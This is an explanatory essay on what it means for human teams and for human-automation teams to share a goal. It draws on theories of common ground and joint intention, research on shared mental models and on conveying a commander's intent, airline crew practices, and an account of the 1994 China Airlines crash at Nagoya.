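# Shared Understanding of Goals in Human Teams and in Human-Automation Teams

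## What it means for a team to share a goal

People who work in a team usually know what they are trying to achieve, know that their colleagues know it too, and feel bound to speak up when something changes. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have each tried to define this kind of shared goal. Their definitions now matter to engineers because automation does much of the work in cockpits, hospitals and offices. Automation means any machine or software that carries out part of a task a person could do, such as an autopilot or an AI agent. An AI agent uses a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots) to plan and take many steps toward a goal that someone states in ordinary language.

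A human-automation team consists of at least one person and one automated system that depend on each other's work for a result. Such a team is usually defined as having a common goal. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams by type. They point out that the usual definitions don't specify what it means to share a goal with an AI, or whether the relevant goal is that of the single task or of the whole team.

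### One diversion, two goals

Suppose a passenger develops chest pain halfway through a long flight, and a doctor on board suspects a heart attack. The captain and first officer decide to divert to the airport that will get the passenger to a hospital with a cardiac unit soonest. Their planning software ranks the airports within reach by fuel and delay. The top-ranked airfield is close to the route and has a good runway, but the town has only a small clinic, while the airport next to a big hospital ranks fourth.

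A goal includes a result, its purpose, the priorities among the things people care about, and the limits on how they may achieve it. The pilots and the software are working toward the same result, a diversion, but they share only part of the goal. The pilots' purpose is to get treatment for someone on board, so reaching the cardiac unit quickly matters more to them than delay or fuel use. Their limits are the fuel on board, the runway and the weather. The software respects those limits, since it lists only airports the aircraft can reach, but it uses the priorities of an ordinary day and does not represent the purpose. It has not malfunctioned, and the same list would be a good one if fog had closed the destination and everyone on board were well.

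The difference in goals can also go unnoticed. If the big hospital had been beside the first airport on the list, the pilots and the software would have chosen the same airport for unrelated reasons, and the crew might have taken this as a sign that the software was solving their problem. If weather then closed that airport, the next cheapest one would move to the top of the list, and the software's choice would no longer match the crew's goal just when they needed a new airport.

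*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), a chapter by human factors researchers on what teamwork would require of machines, gives a more everyday version of the case. A traveller asks an online service for directions. The service can offer only the fastest route, the shortest, or one that avoids highways, but the traveller wants the least confusing route, which depends on which landmarks the traveller will recognise.

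Team members share an understanding of a goal when their ideas of it agree closely enough to act on, each member can rely on that agreement, and each will correct a mismatch. Their ideas can agree without members being able to rely on the agreement, and even when they can rely on it, they may not correct a mismatch.

### Matching pictures of the work

A mental model is a person's working picture of how something operates. A shared mental model is the overlap between team members' knowledge of the task, the equipment and one another; the definition on UC San Diego's *Shared Mental Models* page also includes how the team works toward its task. In 1993 Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse proposed that a team does best when its members share four such models, as described in Lim and Klein's (2006) study of team mental models. The four models cover the equipment; the task, with its procedures and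 strategies; who is responsible for what and how the members deal with each other; and what each teammate knows, does well and tends to do.

Overlapping knowledge is most valuable when team members have no time to talk. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) describe medical and military teams, whose members do highly interdependent work under time pressure and need similar knowledge to anticipate one another's needs and synchronise their actions. Similarly, a first officer who has trained for medical diversions starts looking up hospitals before the captain asks.

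The four-part scheme treats the goal as part of the task rather than as a separate category, so two pilots could have the same understanding of the procedure for diverting and still differ on what this diversion is for. A more basic limit is that two people's understanding can overlap without either of them knowing it. An outsider could establish the overlap, for instance by giving both the same questionnaire. The captain and the first officer may each have privately decided that the cardiac unit comes first, but neither can safely act on that shared priority until each knows that the other has decided the same.

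### Knowing that the other knows

Herbert Clark, a psychologist of language, used the term "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people in a conversation share and know they share. Klein and colleagues applied the idea to teamwork in general, using a relay race as an illustration. The incoming runner calls "stick", and the runner ahead reaches back for the baton. One word is enough because both runners know what it means and know that the other knows.

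Clark divided common ground into three parts, and the diversion has all of them. The first is the initial common ground that the pilots brought on board, which consists of their training, the airline's procedures and what each has heard about the other's habits. The second is the public events so far, such as the doctor's report, if both pilots heard it. If the first officer was on the radio and missed the report, a captain who forgets this will assume that they both know what it said. The third is the current state of the activity, which the pilots read from the fuel gauges, the map and the flight plan on the display. Shared displays help, though people can interpret the same screen differently and assume that they have seen the same thing.

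Klein and colleagues saw one failure so often in their cases that they named it the Fundamental Common Ground Breakdown. Person A believes that person B knows something. B does not know it or realize that he should, so he does not ask. A takes this as confirmation that B knows.

They describe a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami on which this happened. The airline's dispatcher, who plans and follows flights from the ground, saw a line of thunderstorms ahead, agreed a new route with the captain and cleared it with air traffic control. He then turned to the thirty or so other aircraft he was following. The next control centre rejected the new route and put the flight back on the old one. The captain accepted, assuming that this controller knew about the weather. But the controller was concentrating on north-south traffic along Florida's east coast and lacked full weather data for the area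 that worried the captain. The old route trapped the aircraft south of the storms, where it circled until fuel ran low, and the crew finally flew through the weather to land. All three had assumed that they shared the same goals, and the dispatcher, the only one who could have explained the purpose of the new route, did not know that it had been rejected.

The crew with the ill passenger can make the same mistake. When they ask for diversion airports, the software returns a list immediately without requesting more information, so they can easily assume it had everything it needed.

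People can remedy misunderstandings with a grounding act, a move in conversation that checks or confirms understanding. A first officer can ask, "Nearest cardiac unit, so not the first one on the list?" in three seconds. Teams need more of this checking when the stakes are higher. Nods are enough for two people chatting, but two people settling a contract test each other's understanding line by line. Klein and colleagues doubt that repeating messages back solves the problem in general, because people check what they are unsure of, and the dangerous gaps are the ones nobody suspects. After a colleague of theirs passed on only half the materials for a talk, they judged that explaining the overall intent would have worked better than any read-back.

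### Commitment

Common ground covers only the current situation. In the next ten minutes the first officer may learn something that the captain doesn't know, or change his mind, so the two also need some commitment to each other. Klein and colleagues call this commitment the Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to work together, align goals to some degree and repair misunderstandings. Their four requirements for joint activity are that people enter this compact, are predictable to one another, maintain their common ground, and are open to redirection by each other as conditions change. Directability is the ease with which people can redirect a partner in the middle of the work, and it becomes a design property when the partner is a machine.

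The compact needs constant renewal, and it comes in different strengths. An international peacekeeping force may have trouble maintaining one and simplify its plans accordingly. Its sharpest duty concerns leaving. People may drop out of a joint activity, often for good reasons, but they must tell the others. (In 2004 Klein and colleagues doubted that any automation then on the horizon could enter fully into such a compact.)

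*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) tries to state exactly what team members commit to, using a convoy of two cars as an example. Driver A leads until driver B recognises the road home. If each driver only intends to do his part as long as the other does, and both know this, the convoy can easily fail. Once A realises that he doesn't know where B lives, he has no reason to go on leading, and nothing in the arrangement stops him from speeding away. The convoy can fail even when neither driver has given up. If A makes an odd turn, B may conclude that A is lost and go off to find his own way. If B pulls over with engine trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the road and drive on.

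Levesque and colleagues show that a shared goal cannot be defined by treating a pair as one agent. A single person committed to a goal keeps it until he believes that he has reached it or never will. By analogy, a pair would keep their goal until they mutually believed the same. Mutual belief means that each believes something, believes that the other believes it, and so on. This definition fails if A alone discovers that the goal is impossible. A must then drop the goal, so the two no longer both want it, but under the definition both should want it until they mutually believe it is impossible. The commitment also cannot simply lapse when mutual belief lapses, because any uncertainty about a partner would then dissolve the agreement.

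Their solution is the joint persistent goal. Two people have a joint persistent goal p, for a reason q, when three things hold:

1. They mutually believe that p is not yet true.
2. They mutually believe that both of them want p to come true.
3. Until they mutually believe that p is true, or that it never will be, or that q no longer holds, they go on mutually believing that each has p at least as a weak goal.

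In symbols, JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ UNTIL[MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)] WMG(p), where MB stands for mutual belief, MG for the mutual goal of condition 2, WMG for the mutual belief in weak goals of condition 3, and □¬p for "p will never be true". A person has a weak goal if they still want p, if they have found that p is already true and want both parties to know it, or if they have found that p is impossible and want both parties to know that. So a member who privately discovers that p is true or impossible no longer has to pursue it, but now has the goal of telling the partner.

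The 1990 definition explicitly requires members to speak up when the team has reached the goal or cannot reach it. A summary of Cohen and Levesque's *Teamwork* (1991) on MIT OpenCourseWare also includes a third case, when the team no longer has a reason to pursue the goal.

In the diversion, p is "the passenger is in the care of a cardiac unit" and q is "the passenger may be having a heart attack". If the first officer hears by radio that the big hospital has closed its emergency department and no other is in range, p has become impossible, and he must tell the captain before he starts planning anything else. If the doctor tells the captain that it was a panic attack, q is false, and she must tell the first officer. If the captain spends five silent minutes on the phone to the cabin, the first officer keeps preparing for the hospital airport, because he can count on her to tell him if the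 plan is off. Levesque and colleagues admit that this persistence looks odd, since he may be wasting effort, but they argue that a team gets nothing done if its members quit whenever they suspect the goal has been dropped.

The planning software does not represent p or q. Its closest equivalent is the goal "the aircraft lands at an acceptable alternate", and the reason for that goal is that the flight is not going to its destination. A designer could easily add an alert for an airport closing, which would resemble the duty to report impossibility. But the software would not issue an alert if the hospital stopped taking patients, because nothing it represents would have changed.

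The definition has its own drawbacks. It assumes that partners can always communicate and that nobody who judges a goal impossible later reconsiders, but radios can fail and doctors can change their minds. It also rules out a joint persistent goal whenever one party doubts the other's goals, even if the other party sincerely believes they have one.

### Plans that fit together

The philosopher Michael Bratman starts from how individuals plan. In *Shared Cooperative Activity* (Bratman, 1999; first published in 1992), he observes that two people might paint a house together without cooperating, if neither knows of the other or neither cares. Cooperation needs three further features, which *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity* (Hoffman, 2003) lists as responsiveness to each other, commitment to the joint activity, and commitment to supporting each other in it. To explain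 what produces these features, Bratman asks what each person must intend. His latest account, *A Planning Theory of Acting Together* (Bratman, 2022), has five conditions, which the table applies to the diversion.

| Condition | The two pilots | The pilots and the planning software |
|---|---|---|
| Each intends that they do the thing together | Each intends that the two of them get the passenger to the cardiac unit | The pilots intend it; the software ranks airports by the criteria it has |
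| Each intends it to happen partly through the other's intention | The captain relies on the first officer's wanting it too, and does not scheme around him | The pilots use the output, with no matching intention behind it |
| Each intends that their detailed plans fit together, and each responds to the other | If he has prepared for the nearer airport, they notice and sort it out | The two plans clash until a pilot changes the inputs |
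| Each keeps the intention if, and only if, the other does | Neither would carry on with the diversion alone | The ranking is the same whether or not the pilots still want it |
| All of this is out in the open | They have said it, or can see it | The list gives no hint of what it leaves out |

The second condition excludes what Bratman (2014) called the "mafia sense" of going somewhere together, in which one party travels in the trunk of the other's car. The third matters most for the diversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates it with two people who both intend to paint the house, one of them green all over and the other purple all over. Their agreement is as limited as the pilots' and the software's agreement to divert. Plans that fit by luck don't meet the condition either. Each party must intend the plans to fit and be ready to restore the fit, which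 was missing when the cheapest airport happened to have the hospital beside it.

Bratman offers the five conditions as sufficient for acting together and leaves open whether they are necessary, so the table does not prove that the software can share nothing. He also sets aside relations of authority, so his model suits duets and quartets better than orchestras with conductors. The model fits the pilots imperfectly because a cockpit has a captain, and it fits the software even less well because people mostly direct automation rather than bargain with it.

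Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, thinks the first officer owes it to the captain to speak up. In her example, Jack and Sue are out walking together and Jack gets too far ahead. Sue is entitled to rebuke him, and Gilbert infers that acting together inherently obligates each person to the other, and that neither can withdraw without the other's agreement. Bratman replies that such obligations are common but not essential, since a string quartet whose members all deny owing each other anything can still play beautifully, because each intends that they play and adjusts to the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many find Gilbert's ban on one-sided withdrawal too strong. For working teams, the weaker rule of the Basic Compact, that a member may leave but must say so, seems right. Another advantage of this rule is that an engineer can check whether a system follows it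 without first deciding whether software can have obligations.

### How alike the goals have to be

Team members can share a goal for different reasons, as long as the difference would not change a decision they have yet to make. In Bratman's lecture, two people paint a house together, one because he cannot stand the colour and the other because he cannot stand the mildew. Their partnership would have a problem if someone suggested a mildew treatment that left the old colour in place. Similarly, one pilot may want to save a life and the other to stay out of an inquiry, and both will pick the hospital airport, but a pilot who wanted to save fuel would pick a different one.

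People in a joint activity need not have a common goal in the ordinary sense. Klein and colleagues contrast relay runners, who all want their team to win, with motorists, each of whom only wants to get home safely. Motorists still hold to a Basic Compact, under which people relax some of their own short-term aims so that the joint activity can go on. They signal, they brake predictably, and a driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the emergency blinkers to warn others not to expect the usual behaviour. Levesque and colleagues see teamwork in the convoy but not in ordinary traffic. Klein and colleagues also deny that motorists form a team. They are describing the least that coordination requires, and the convoy requires more. The diversion involves both minimal coordination and teamwork. The air traffic controller who clears a path for the flight wants orderly traffic and needs to know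 only that this aircraft has a medical emergency. The first officer, who has to choose among airports, also needs to know the purpose and the priorities.

Team members' knowledge can differ just as widely. Klein and colleagues describe common ground as a process of testing and repairing what people understand together, rather than "a state of having the same knowledge, data, and goals." They argue that different points of view may improve a team's work by forcing its members to reconcile them. When a passenger falls ill on a flight, the doctor knows the patient, the captain knows the aircraft, and a dispatcher on the ground may know which hospital has a surgeon on duty. Teaching all of this to everyone would not help. But if the doctor says that the passenger is stable for the next hour, the captain has to understand that this affects where to land, because a better hospital farther away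 may now be the right choice.

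## How well human teams share a goal, and how they do it

Researchers first became interested in shared knowledge because expert teams could coordinate without talking, as when a first officer looks up hospitals before the captain asks. Cannon-Bowers and Salas noticed this in 1990, according to *Cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017). Later researchers measured how much shared knowledge helps a team, and a few tested whether people act as their superior intended once a plan breaks down. Their results set a realistic standard for human-automation teams that is lower than many people would expect.

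### How much shared knowledge helps

In *The influence of shared mental models on team process and performance* (Mathieu, Goodwin and Heffner, 2000), 56 pairs of undergraduates flew a series of missions in a combat flight simulation on a personal computer. Each student separately rated how closely the items on a list were related, two items at a time. For example, a student who thinks of airspeed and altitude as parts of one decision would give that pair a high rating. The researchers then correlated the two students' ratings, using a method that *Evaluating shared mental model measures* identifies as the quadratic assignment procedure. A high correlation means that the two students organise the subject in similar ways.

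Student pairs with more similar mental models of the task or the team later worked together better and performed better. Once the researchers accounted for how well each pair worked together, similarity had no further link with performance. So similar models seem to have improved performance by improving teamwork, for instance by letting one student anticipate what the other would need.

This is good evidence that similarity and success are correlated, but weaker evidence that similarity causes success, since able students may understand the game and also play it well. The ratings also can't show whether the students knew they thought alike. According to *Sharing time and goals in dyads*, partners who don't know they share a model may not reliably act on it.

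Results from working teams have been less clear. *Investigating linear and interactive effects of shared mental models on safety* (Smith-Jentsch, Mathieu and Kraiger, 2005) compared the mental models of 306 air traffic controllers with safety and efficiency records from 47 airports. Neither safety nor efficiency improved steadily as the controllers' models became more similar. The study measured two types of shared model, and the relationship between one type and these outcomes depended on the level of the other.

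*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, gives the best overall estimate of how performance relates to "team cognition", the way a team's knowledge is organised and spread among its members. It pools 231 correlations from 65 studies of 3,738 teams. The overall correlation was .38, where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If both measures follow bell curves, a team in the better half for cognition has about a 62 percent chance of being in the better half for performance. The correlation was .31 when researchers used objective measures of performance, such as simulation scores, and .44 when they used ratings by supervisors or the teams themselves. Some of that gap may be bias, since raters who see a team thinking alike may rate its performance higher for that reason. The correlation was nearly the same in the laboratory (.37) and in the field (.35).

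DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus also asked whether cognition helps explain team performance beyond teamwork behaviour and cohesion. Those two together explained 11.6 percent of the differences in performance between teams, and adding cognition raised this to 18.4 percent. On this evidence, shared knowledge does more for performance than improve teamwork, which doesn't quite fit what Mathieu and colleagues found with their students. This may be partly because the larger analysis also counted a different kind of knowledge, in which members know different things and know who knows what.

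That second kind had the stronger link with performance in most of the comparisons:

| Kind of team | Correlation of similar or accurate knowledge with performance | Correlation of knowing who knows what with performance |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | .32 | .44 |
| Action teams, such as surgical and combat teams | .25 | .47 |
| Decision-making teams, such as management teams | .40 | .30 |
| Project teams, such as engineering teams | .52 | .54 |

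The .52 is based on only three correlations from 100 teams. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus expected similar knowledge to matter most in action teams, which have the least time to talk. Similar knowledge was more strongly linked to good teamwork in action teams than in decision-making teams, but less strongly linked to performance. The usual argument that people under time pressure need matching knowledge is therefore only partly right; they also need to know whom to ask.

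The analysis sorts knowledge into knowledge of the task and of the team, and does not report goals separately, so it doesn't show that a team can divide up its goal the way it divides up its expertise. The pilots in the diversion can leave the cardiology to the doctor. But if one pilot puts the cardiac unit first and the other puts fuel first, knowing each other's specialty won't help them much.

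### When the plan stops fitting

US Army orders contain a statement of the commander's intent. It gives the operation's purpose and the result the commander wants, so that subordinates can still act sensibly when the plan no longer applies. Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent In Military Command and Control Systems*, tested whether such statements work.

Shattuck, an Army officer, describes the study in Military Review (2000). Four battalion commanders took part, each with four company commanders. The battalion commanders and their staffs started from a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write theirs, which they briefed back to their battalion commander.

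An investigator read the orders and invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, something stopped the companies from completing their mission, although they could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, the companies finished the mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The intent statements gave enough information to guide a decision in both cases. The battalion commanders said what they would expect the company commanders to do. The company commanders then reasoned aloud on videotape about what they would do, and the battalion commanders watched the tapes and judged whether the answers matched their own.

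They judged that 17 of the 32 answers matched the intent, or 53 percent. In three of the 17, the company commander chose the right action only because he misread the situation. In another three, the action differed substantially from what the battalion commander wanted, but the battalion commander accepted it because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the company commanders matched the intent in 11 of 32 cases, or 34 percent.

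The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. Successful commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and the procedures, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally didn't mention the intent statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even though an event elsewhere on the battlefield had put the larger goal at risk. A few would not act until they had more information, and one planned a move that he had no time to complete. In some cases, a battalion commander and a company commander understood a standard term such as "delay" differently.

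The study is small, and its standard is strict. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the battalion commander's own, though a different action might also have served his purpose. The company commanders also had to answer without consulting him, whereas in the field they might have been able to radio him. The 34 percent therefore measures how well a statement given in advance conveys a goal when nobody can ask questions. Even so, these were professionals with the same training, and the company commanders had spent a week on their own orders and briefed them back. Those briefings evidently failed to expose many of the differences, probably because they covered the plan, and the differences arose in situations the plan didn't cover.

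Shattuck and Woods partly blame how commanders write their statements of intent. The Army teaches commanders to include a purpose, a method and an end state, and the method sections were often very specific. A detailed method doesn't help subordinates once something unexpected makes it unworkable. It would help them more to know the intended result and the limits within which they may look for another way to achieve it. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who wrote a long statement telling each unit what to do. When a battalion commander later asked what his mission was, the brigade commander replied, with some irritation, that the battalion had to take care of one particular thing or another task force would not get through. Shattuck thinks this reply was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one, because it gave a priority and the reason for it.

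But a commander can also say too little. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, General Moshe Dayan could give an Israeli unit its target, its direction of advance and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal, and tell it not to ask for reinforcements. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. The brigade commanders each had a goal and plenty of freedom, but they didn't coordinate with one another.

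Shattuck recommends that commanders explain how they reached a decision, as well as what they want and why, so that subordinates learn to reason like their commanders. He also suggests turning the experiment into training. A unit's executive officer would write three to five unexpected situations, record the commander and each subordinate separately as they reason about them, and then bring everyone together to compare the recordings.

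### What airline crews do

Airline crews state a goal in advance and also have a set of habits for checking it while they work. Most of these habits are part of crew resource management, which trains crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to them. *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)*, by NASA researchers Shively, Lachter and colleagues, describes the history of this training. By the 1970s aircraft had become so reliable that most new accidents involved failures of the crew. One airliner ran out of fuel, and another crashed while a faulty landing-gear indicator distracted its crew. The first courses borrowed personality assessments from business schools, and pilots didn't like them much. Over about two decades, airlines moved to teaching specific behaviours that an instructor can observe in a simulator.

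A flight crew's shared understanding starts before its members meet. Two pilots who are strangers can fly a complex aircraft together at short notice because both have learned the same standard operating procedures. These include checklists, standard phrases for particular moments, and the conditions an aircraft must meet to continue an approach. Each pilot also has a fair idea of how skilled the other will be and what they will do. The procedures largely set the priorities of an ordinary flight, so the pilots don't have to negotiate them.

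Procedures help less in unusual situations. Shattuck and Woods cite a field study of technicians working with a diagnostic computer system, in which the correct solution departed from the prepared procedure in 78 percent of cases. They also cite research on nuclear power plants, which found that some operators erred by following the rules when circumstances called for something else, and others by improvising without knowing enough to reach the recovery goal.

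The briefing covers what is particular to this flight. The captain goes through the plan and the likely threats, such as bad weather or an inexperienced colleague, and the crew can agree in advance how to handle them. The briefing also sets the tone, which affects whether a junior pilot will speak up later. In the diversion, a useful briefing might take one sentence: "We're going where they can treat a heart attack soonest, fuel and runway permitting." That sentence gives the result, the purpose, the main priority and two limits, and the first officer could use it to choose another airport if the first one closed.

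During the flight, crews use a technique called "verbalize, verify, monitor", which has three steps:

1. The pilot who is about to act says so, as a statement ("I intend to turn right") or as a question ("Is the next turn to the right?").
2. The other pilot checks that the action fits the team's current goals, and answers.
3. The first pilot acts, and both watch to see that the aircraft does what they expected.

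Pilots do this when they change the autopilot's mode and when they taxi at an unfamiliar airport, where the pilot steering calls out each turn well in advance. The second step matters most for sharing a goal. If the captain says, "I'm setting course for the first airport on the list," the first officer has a chance to remember that the town has only a clinic. The pilots can then discover the mismatch before the aircraft turns, even if neither suspected one.

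Crews learn that communication is complete only when the receiver has the message and the sender has had feedback. In the three-way communication of nuclear control rooms, the receiver repeats an instruction and the sender confirms that the repetition is right. This catches misheard words but, as Klein and colleagues warned, is less effective against gaps in understanding that nobody suspects. For example, a first officer can repeat the name of an airport perfectly without knowing why the captain chose it.

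When conditions or goals change, the crew pauses to brief again, as they would if the doctor decided that the passenger had only had a panic attack. The pilots may also redistribute the work. The captain might work through a checklist and have the first officer both fly and talk to air traffic control, which is normally the job of the pilot who isn't flying. The new briefing reaches only the people who hear it, so someone must also update the automation.

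Earlier generations of pilots tried to perform almost perfectly and tended to play down their errors, because they were penalized for admitting them. Pilots now learn that individuals will make errors and that the team should catch them before they endanger the aircraft. This may make it easier for a pilot to admit to having misunderstood what the crew is doing.

The evidence for these practices is less exact than the evidence on mental models. An early study suggested that a captain's leadership and communication style was related to the crew's performance, and later research supported this. Shively and colleagues say decades of work on teamwork contributed to aviation's safety record, but aircraft and their instruments improved over the same decades, and the accident record alone isn't enough to separate the causes.

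### Seven principles of human teamwork

Nuclear power plants have reached similar conclusions about teamwork. Joe, O'Hara and colleagues (2014), in *Identifying Requirements for Effective Human-Automation Teamwork*, reviewed research on teams in general and on nuclear control-room crews in particular. In one of the studies they cite, crews did better in simulated emergencies when members communicated more, spoke up about changes they saw in the plant, and kept more closely to three-way communication. Joe and colleagues drew seven principles from the whole body of research:

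1. Members believe in the team, meaning that they think working together benefits them all (or know that their pay depends on it).
2. They communicate effectively, since this is how they exchange information, coordinate their work and build trust.
3. They have good leadership, from the appointed leader and informally from one another.
4. They monitor the performance of the group and of each member, and give feedback.
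5. They coordinate and help one another, which requires some overlap in what they can do and a willingness to ask for help.
6. They are aware of what affects their work together, including differences in personality and ability, time pressure and uncertain information.
7. They know that each person's mental model is unique and that it is hard to create a shared one.

Other researchers have produced a similar list. *State of science* (Roberts, Webster and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that Salas, Sims and Burke distilled from more than 130 earlier ones. Their model also includes leadership, mutual monitoring, backing one another up and commitment to the team. Few studies have tested how the parts of the model relate to one another, according to the paper, so both lists are better read as summaries of experience than as proven methods.

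The seventh principle is unusual because it asks team members to be aware of a weakness. People notice only part of what happens around them and remember it imperfectly, so each builds a slightly different picture of the same situation and then has trouble explaining it to others. Joe and colleagues found a related mistake in the research. People tend to assume that if they know what is happening in the plant, they also know what their colleagues are thinking and doing. An operator who makes this assumption may skip a check on a colleague's work because the instruments look normal. A team that accepts the seventh principle has a reason to ask even when everything seems clear. (Automation meets these principles only in part.)

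### Why imperfect sharing is usually enough

Human teams work partly because people can fill gaps in what they have been told by reasoning from their own minds, though even professional officers can match their commander's intent only a third of the time. The first officer doesn't need to be told that a heart attack is urgent, that the passenger is frightened, or that an airport with a good runway and no doctor is useless. He can ask himself what he would want in the captain's place and usually come close. Shattuck and Woods want commanders to strengthen this ability, so that a subordinate responds as the commander would if the commander could see the same scene. Their results also show its limits, since many of the company commanders guessed wrong despite sharing their commander's training and profession.

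People also have a stake in the result. Roberts and colleagues treat this as a basic difference between a team and a group, because team members share the benefits of success and the consequences of failure. A first officer is on the same aircraft as the captain and would face the same inquiry if something went wrong, so he has a reason to keep considering whether the plan makes sense after he has finished his own part of it. This stake makes team members likely to care about problems that nobody assigned to them, but it doesn't guarantee effort. Joe and colleagues recommend monitoring individual contributions partly because people tend to do less when they can hide in a group.

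Most importantly, people can usually repair a misunderstanding by asking a question, which takes a few seconds. The answer can correct their understanding of the intended result, its purpose and the priorities at once. The company commanders in the Army exercise had no such conversation with their superior, but a cockpit crew can have one at almost any point in the flight. Two pilots who begin a diversion with different airports in mind can therefore still land at the right one if one of them says aloud where they are going and the other is listening.

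## Why automation does not share the goal as a colleague does

Cockpit software of the 1990s and early 2000s could not process what one pilot told the other about where they were going, and it had no representation of the crew's purpose to compare the remark with. Researchers who studied such systems concluded that people and automation would only partly share a goal. Some of their reasons depend on what engineers could build at the time and others on what a machine is, so better engineering weakens some more than others.

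### The forecasts of 2004, 2012 and 2014

Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the Basic Compact as people do with one another. Besides following instructions, a machine would have to understand and accept the joint goal and its own role, signal when it could not or would not continue, and recognise the same signals from its partners. They called this gap between people and machines a "basic coordinative asymmetry".

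This forecast rules out only full participation in the compact. Klein and colleagues could imagine future software entering a weaker compact and belonging to a team as a young child can, taking language literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. A five-year-old who helps with the dishes may not save an adult any effort, because the adult has to watch the child instead of washing plates. Teaming software with people was harder than teaming it with other software, where they reported some success. Programs built on formal models of shared intention, in the tradition of Cohen and Levesque, could notify one another when one failed and could no longer do its part.

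Marc Steinberg reached a similar view in 2012, as Joe and colleagues report. He argued that automation could not fully capture what an operator intends or adapt to situations its designer had not considered. He therefore thought it might be unrealistic, at least in the near term, to expect automation to be a teammate in the way a person is, and he urged researchers to consider other kinds of relationship. In his 2019 slides, *Explainable AI, Transparency, and Human Machine Teaming*, Steinberg places teaming on a spectrum that includes falcons and working dogs. A falcon is competent at one narrow task. A working dog also has a limited range of tasks, but it picks up many human cues without being taught them. Both animals do good work for people without knowing much about why their handlers want it done.

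Joe and colleagues made the most systematic comparison in 2014. They compared each of their seven principles of human teamwork with the limits they had found in research on human-automation teams.

| What good human teams do | Where automation falls short |
|---|---|
| Believe in the team | An appeal to team spirit does not change what a program does, and the program has no sense of responsibility |
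| Communicate effectively | People and automation exchange information in restrictive formats, often clumsily, and interact little when the automation does most of the work |
| Have good leadership | Automation is indifferent to how well people lead, and would probably do little for morale if it led |
| Monitor one another and give feedback | People and automation each have trouble anticipating the other's intentions and actions, and the team's goals |
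| Coordinate and help | Automation has limited ability to notice that someone needs help, or to adapt outside the conditions it was built for |
| Know what affects their work together | Automation does not feel anxiety or time pressure as people do, and dealing with it can add to people's workload |
| Know that mental models differ | People and automation have difficulty building a shared model of the situation |

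The rows on communication, monitoring, coordination and mental models bear directly on sharing a goal, and the others less so. A program that does not respond to the quality of leadership may still have the right goal, and a program may handle an emergency better because it feels no anxiety. Joe and colleagues say that automation need not share the human weaknesses behind most teamwork problems. They based their comparison on earlier studies, which they interpreted with nuclear control rooms in mind, and they limit their conclusion to near-term technology.

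Automation can also weaken goal sharing among the people around it. Joe and colleagues describe a nuclear utility that introduced a computer-based system for emergency procedures. The system took over so much of the data gathering and step tracking that the supervisor could run a procedure alone. In simulator sessions, the other operators mostly waited for occasional requests to operate a control. They told the researchers they had lost track of the procedure and weren't sure what to do. Neither the designers nor the plant's staff had expected this.

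### Nagoya, 26 April 1994

The crash of China Airlines flight 140 shows what can happen when a crew and its automation use the same controls for different goals. The aircraft, an Airbus A300-600R, was approaching Nagoya from Taipei on a clear night with 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the flight from its recorders and found no malfunction that contributed to the crash (*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 1996).

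The elevators are hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose up or down when a pilot moves the control wheel. They are attached to the horizontal stabilizer, a much larger surface that tilts more slowly to balance the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pushing or pulling the wheel. A go-around is an abandoned landing, in which engine power is increased and the aircraft climbs away.

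1. The first officer, flying by hand at about 1,070 feet, accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. The engines sped up, the flight guidance changed to go-around mode, and the aircraft levelled off above its approach path.
2. Five seconds later the captain told him that he had triggered the lever, and then told him to "disengage it". The cockpit display showed the words GO AROUND.
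3. Thirteen seconds after the first officer touched the lever, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots. The recordings don't reveal which pilot, or why. The crew may have wanted help in getting back to the approach path, but go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots began to fly a climb.
4. The first officer was pushing the wheel forward to descend, which tilted the elevators nose-down. The autopilots could not overcome his push on the elevators, but they still controlled the stabilizer. In about 18 seconds they tilted it almost as far nose-up as it would go. At first the two surfaces roughly cancelled each other out, and when the first officer reduced power the aircraft even started to descend.
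5. The captain pointed out twice more that they were in go-around mode. The first officer may have tried to change to landing mode, but the landing button alone could not cancel a go-around. He first had to select other modes for both the vertical and the horizontal path.
6. At 44 seconds the first officer switched the autopilots off. The stabilizer stayed where it was, and he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down.
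7. At 52 seconds a function that protects against stalling detected that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, and raised the engines toward full power. With the stabilizer tilted nose-up, the extra power lifted the nose further.
8. The captain took the controls at 58 seconds and pushed the wheel fully forward, without success. At 66 seconds he gave up the landing and added power to go around. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees, the aircraft lost speed and stalled, and it hit the ground beside the runway 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the lever. The crash killed 264 people.

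The captain finally decided to climb away 22 seconds after the first officer switched off the autopilots, which had been directing the aircraft toward the same goal.

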